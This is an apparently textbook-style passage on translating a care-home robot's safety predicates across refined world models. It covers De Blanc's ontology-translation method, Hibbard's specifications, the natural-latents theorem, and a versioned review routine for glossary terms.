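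De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A translation φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and another translation, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, goes the other way. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method minimises the total of four kinds of mismatch:

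| Mismatch | What the translation should reproduce |
| --- | --- |
| D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ), for each action x | The new model's moves, by translating into the old model, acting there and translating back |
| D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹), for each action x | The old model's moves, by way of the new model |
| D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) | The new model's sensor readings |
| D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹) | The old model's sensor readings |

For matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between corresponding columns. Once the program has found φ, composing the old goal with φ gives the new goal, as it did with h. Unlike h, φ can map one new state to a distribution over several old ones.

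The example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. It found several different local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

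| New cell | Old cell |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with weight 0.503, 3 with weight 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end translates cleanly between the two models, so the agent still wants to stand there, as most people would expect. De Blanc's claim that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the two ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

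The middle cell would cause trouble if a safety rule depended on it. Suppose a robot standing in old cell 3 blocked a fire door, so that Harmful was true there and false elsewhere. In the new model, Harmful is true in cell 4, false in cells 1, 2 and 5, and has the value 0.496 in cell 3. A verifier that requires a true or false value could use a cut-off of 0.5, which would make cell 3 harmless. But both corridors are symmetrical, so the mirror image of this translation fits exactly as well, and it gives cell 3 a value of 0.503. The random numbers the program started with would then determine whether the robot may stop there.

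Treating 0.496 as a probability of harm is no better. It would imply a 99.9% chance of at least one harm in ten visits to the cell, assuming each visit is independent. But a robot in that cell either blocks the door on every visit or never does. The value measures how closely cell 3 behaves like the old cells, and the verifier should treat it as "unknown" until somebody checks the cell in person.

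De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. The method also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and changes to an agent's sensors or motors. The last gap is serious for the care home, where a new skin sensor prompted the refinement. A deeper problem is that the translation depends only on the structure of the two models. If a free yes and a frightened yes lead to the same movements and sensor readings, the criterion could still translate both as consent.

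Another approach is to skip the translation and apply the original description of a concept to the new model. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining an agent's goals through specifications, which can include text, images and sounds, that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. This is an advantage for a safety rule because a failed match is visible, whereas a bad translation may go unnoticed.

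The care home already has such descriptions in its recognition rules. The description "a living human being" doesn't mention a detector score, so an engineer can apply it to any model. Applying it is easier if people can read the new model. For example, the agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) works out its own object types, properties and relations from experience. It stores a description of them in ordinary language alongside an executable program, so a person could search that description for something that fits the rule.

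### Which concepts should survive any good model

Some concepts may be so useful for making sense of the world that every good model has to contain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities for two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a *latent*, a variable that nobody observes directly, which explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. In the care home, Alice's model could be the old one and Bob's the new one. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

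- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, a dealer tosses a coin to choose between a red-backed and a blue-backed pack. The dealer draws a card, puts it back, shuffles and draws again. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two cards, front and back. The colour of the pack is a natural latent because we can learn it from either card alone, and once we know it, seeing the first card doesn't help us predict the second.

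Wentworth and Lorell prove that if both latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because the information the two observables share must pass through Bob's latent, so if each observable alone reveals Alice's latent, Bob's latent must reveal it too. Redundancy is also necessary. X₁ itself trivially satisfies mediation, so Bob could use it as his latent, and Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂.

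The theorem allows for small errors. If Bob's latent misses mediation by ε₁ bits, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each batch, which is in effect whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The bias explains everything the batches have in common, so ε₁ is zero, and the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

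Temperature is one of their intuitive examples. We can determine it almost exactly from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, distant chunks are nearly independent. De Blanc's story about the temperature-keeping agent is therefore less worrying than it seems. Translating atoms into a quantum model may be hard, but the quantum model should still contain temperature.

### Whether "person", "harm" and "consent" qualify

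The proof requires Bob's latent to satisfy mediation, but Alice's only has to satisfy redundancy. We can therefore check whether a word should carry over to any new model that fully explains the observations by asking whether we could tell from each separate observation alone if the word applies.

| Term | Two separate observations | Does either one settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human(b) | A view of the face, the sound of the voice | Nearly always |
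| NewMark(c, b) | A nurse's examination in the evening, another the next morning | Usually |
| Harmful(c, b) | The state of the skin, the resident's own rating | No |
| Yes(b, q, t) | The sound recording, the witness's note | Usually |
| Consented(b, c) | The sound recording, her behaviour during the lift | No |

Of the three words, "person" keeps the most stable mapping when the world model is refined. Wentworth and Lorell point to some general evidence that minds share concepts like this. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidates for a word's meaning before they hear it. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognize.

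The guarantee is still weak for a safety proof. Suppose half the bodies the robot meets are human, and each of two cameras tells whether a body is human with 99% accuracy. Each camera leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so a new model that satisfies mediation leaves at most 0.16 bits. A model that settled 84% of cases and left the other 16% completely open would meet that limit. Guesses about the open cases would be wrong half the time, so the robot would misclassify 8% of all bodies. That 8% is also an average, and the errors may be concentrated among residents under blankets.

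"Harm" fails because a grip can leave a mark without causing pain, or cause pain without leaving a mark. Neither observation shows how the grip compares with a nurse's lift, because that lift never took place. As in the example of the two drugs with equal survival rates, two models could match on every recorded lift but differ on whether the 9:40 grip did any harm.

For "consent", a refined world model will probably still represent the spoken yes, but probably not whether that yes was valid. The resident's later words and actions may not show whether a false statement about bruising changed her answer. The 30-minute limit is a rule the home chose, not a hidden feature of the world. The home could change it to 60 minutes tomorrow without changing any observation, so a model could not learn the number 30 from data.

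This supports Jackson's advice to designate terms that people can easily recognize and define the rest from them. Human, NewMark and Yes have a reasonable chance of carrying over to a new model. Harmful and Consented are unlikely to carry over by themselves, but their written definitions do carry over once the engineer has found the terms they are built from.

The theorem has limitations even for the easy terms. It assumes that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, whereas engineers usually replace a model because the new one predicts better. If the models still agree about some observations, the theorem applies only to those. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and for many divisions no natural latent exists. The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists but doesn't show how to find it, so an engineer may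 know that "person" is somewhere among a million unlabelled variables and be unable to locate it.

### A routine for each new version

Since none of these methods works for every word, the home needs to check each new model against what people have already decided. It can start by giving every glossary entry a version number. The whole number changes when a verdict changes, and the decimal changes when the formal condition is different but all verdicts are the same. For the force reading, the record might look like this:

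| Version of "harmful" | World model | Condition | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 | Force above 100 N | First approved version |
| 2.0 | 2 | Force above 100 N, or at least 40 N on fragile skin | The skin sensor split a state, and the home asked people again |
| 2.1 | 3 | The same, with force calculated from separate readings for the two pads | An abstraction map exists, and no verdict changed |

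The home also keeps the cases that residents, families and staff have judged, and reruns all of them on each new model. Each stored case should include the description that people read, their answers and reasons, and any raw sensor data. The old model's variables are not enough, because a case stored as "70 N, forearm, bruise" has no value for skin fragility and the new model can't classify it. A photograph or a nurse's note might supply the missing value.

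A rerun can match people's verdict, differ from it, or give none because information is missing. Suppose 200 of the cases are a random sample of real lifts, and the rerun matches people's verdicts on all of them. By the earlier 3/P bound, the home can be 95% confident that the new model changes the verdict on at most 1.5% of lifts like these. The guarantee weakens if engineers adjust the model until the stored cases pass, so somebody outside the engineering team should keep some of the cases hidden from them and replace those cases from time to time.

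It is worth recording how each verdict changes over several versions. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues that a causal verdict that stops changing as one adds variables is a strong reason to accept the model as sufficient. Conversely, if the 9:40 grip counts as harmful in version 2, harmless in version 3 and harmful again in version 4, the definition probably depends on something the engineers have not yet modelled properly.

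Some findings call only for a new proof, while others have to go back to whoever approved the meaning.

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The new model allows a move that the old one lacked | Repeat the proof |
| A recognition rule matches nothing in the new model, or matches several things | Suspend the predicate and review it |
| A judged case changes its verdict | Correct the condition, or seek renewed approval |
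| An old state splits into parts with different outcomes | Ask people about those parts, then seek approval for the new label |
| A translation gives a predicate a value between 0 and 1 | Treat it as unknown until somebody has inspected the case |
| A year passes without any of these | Ask people about a sample of old cases again, since their views may have changed |

The robot has to use some model during a review. Programmers often go back to the previous version when an update causes problems, which is sensible if the new model fails to recognize residents. It would be a mistake after the skin sensor's findings, because the previous model classifies a 90 N grip on fragile skin as harmless. The robot should then keep the new model and treat the disputed contacts as harmful until people have judged them.
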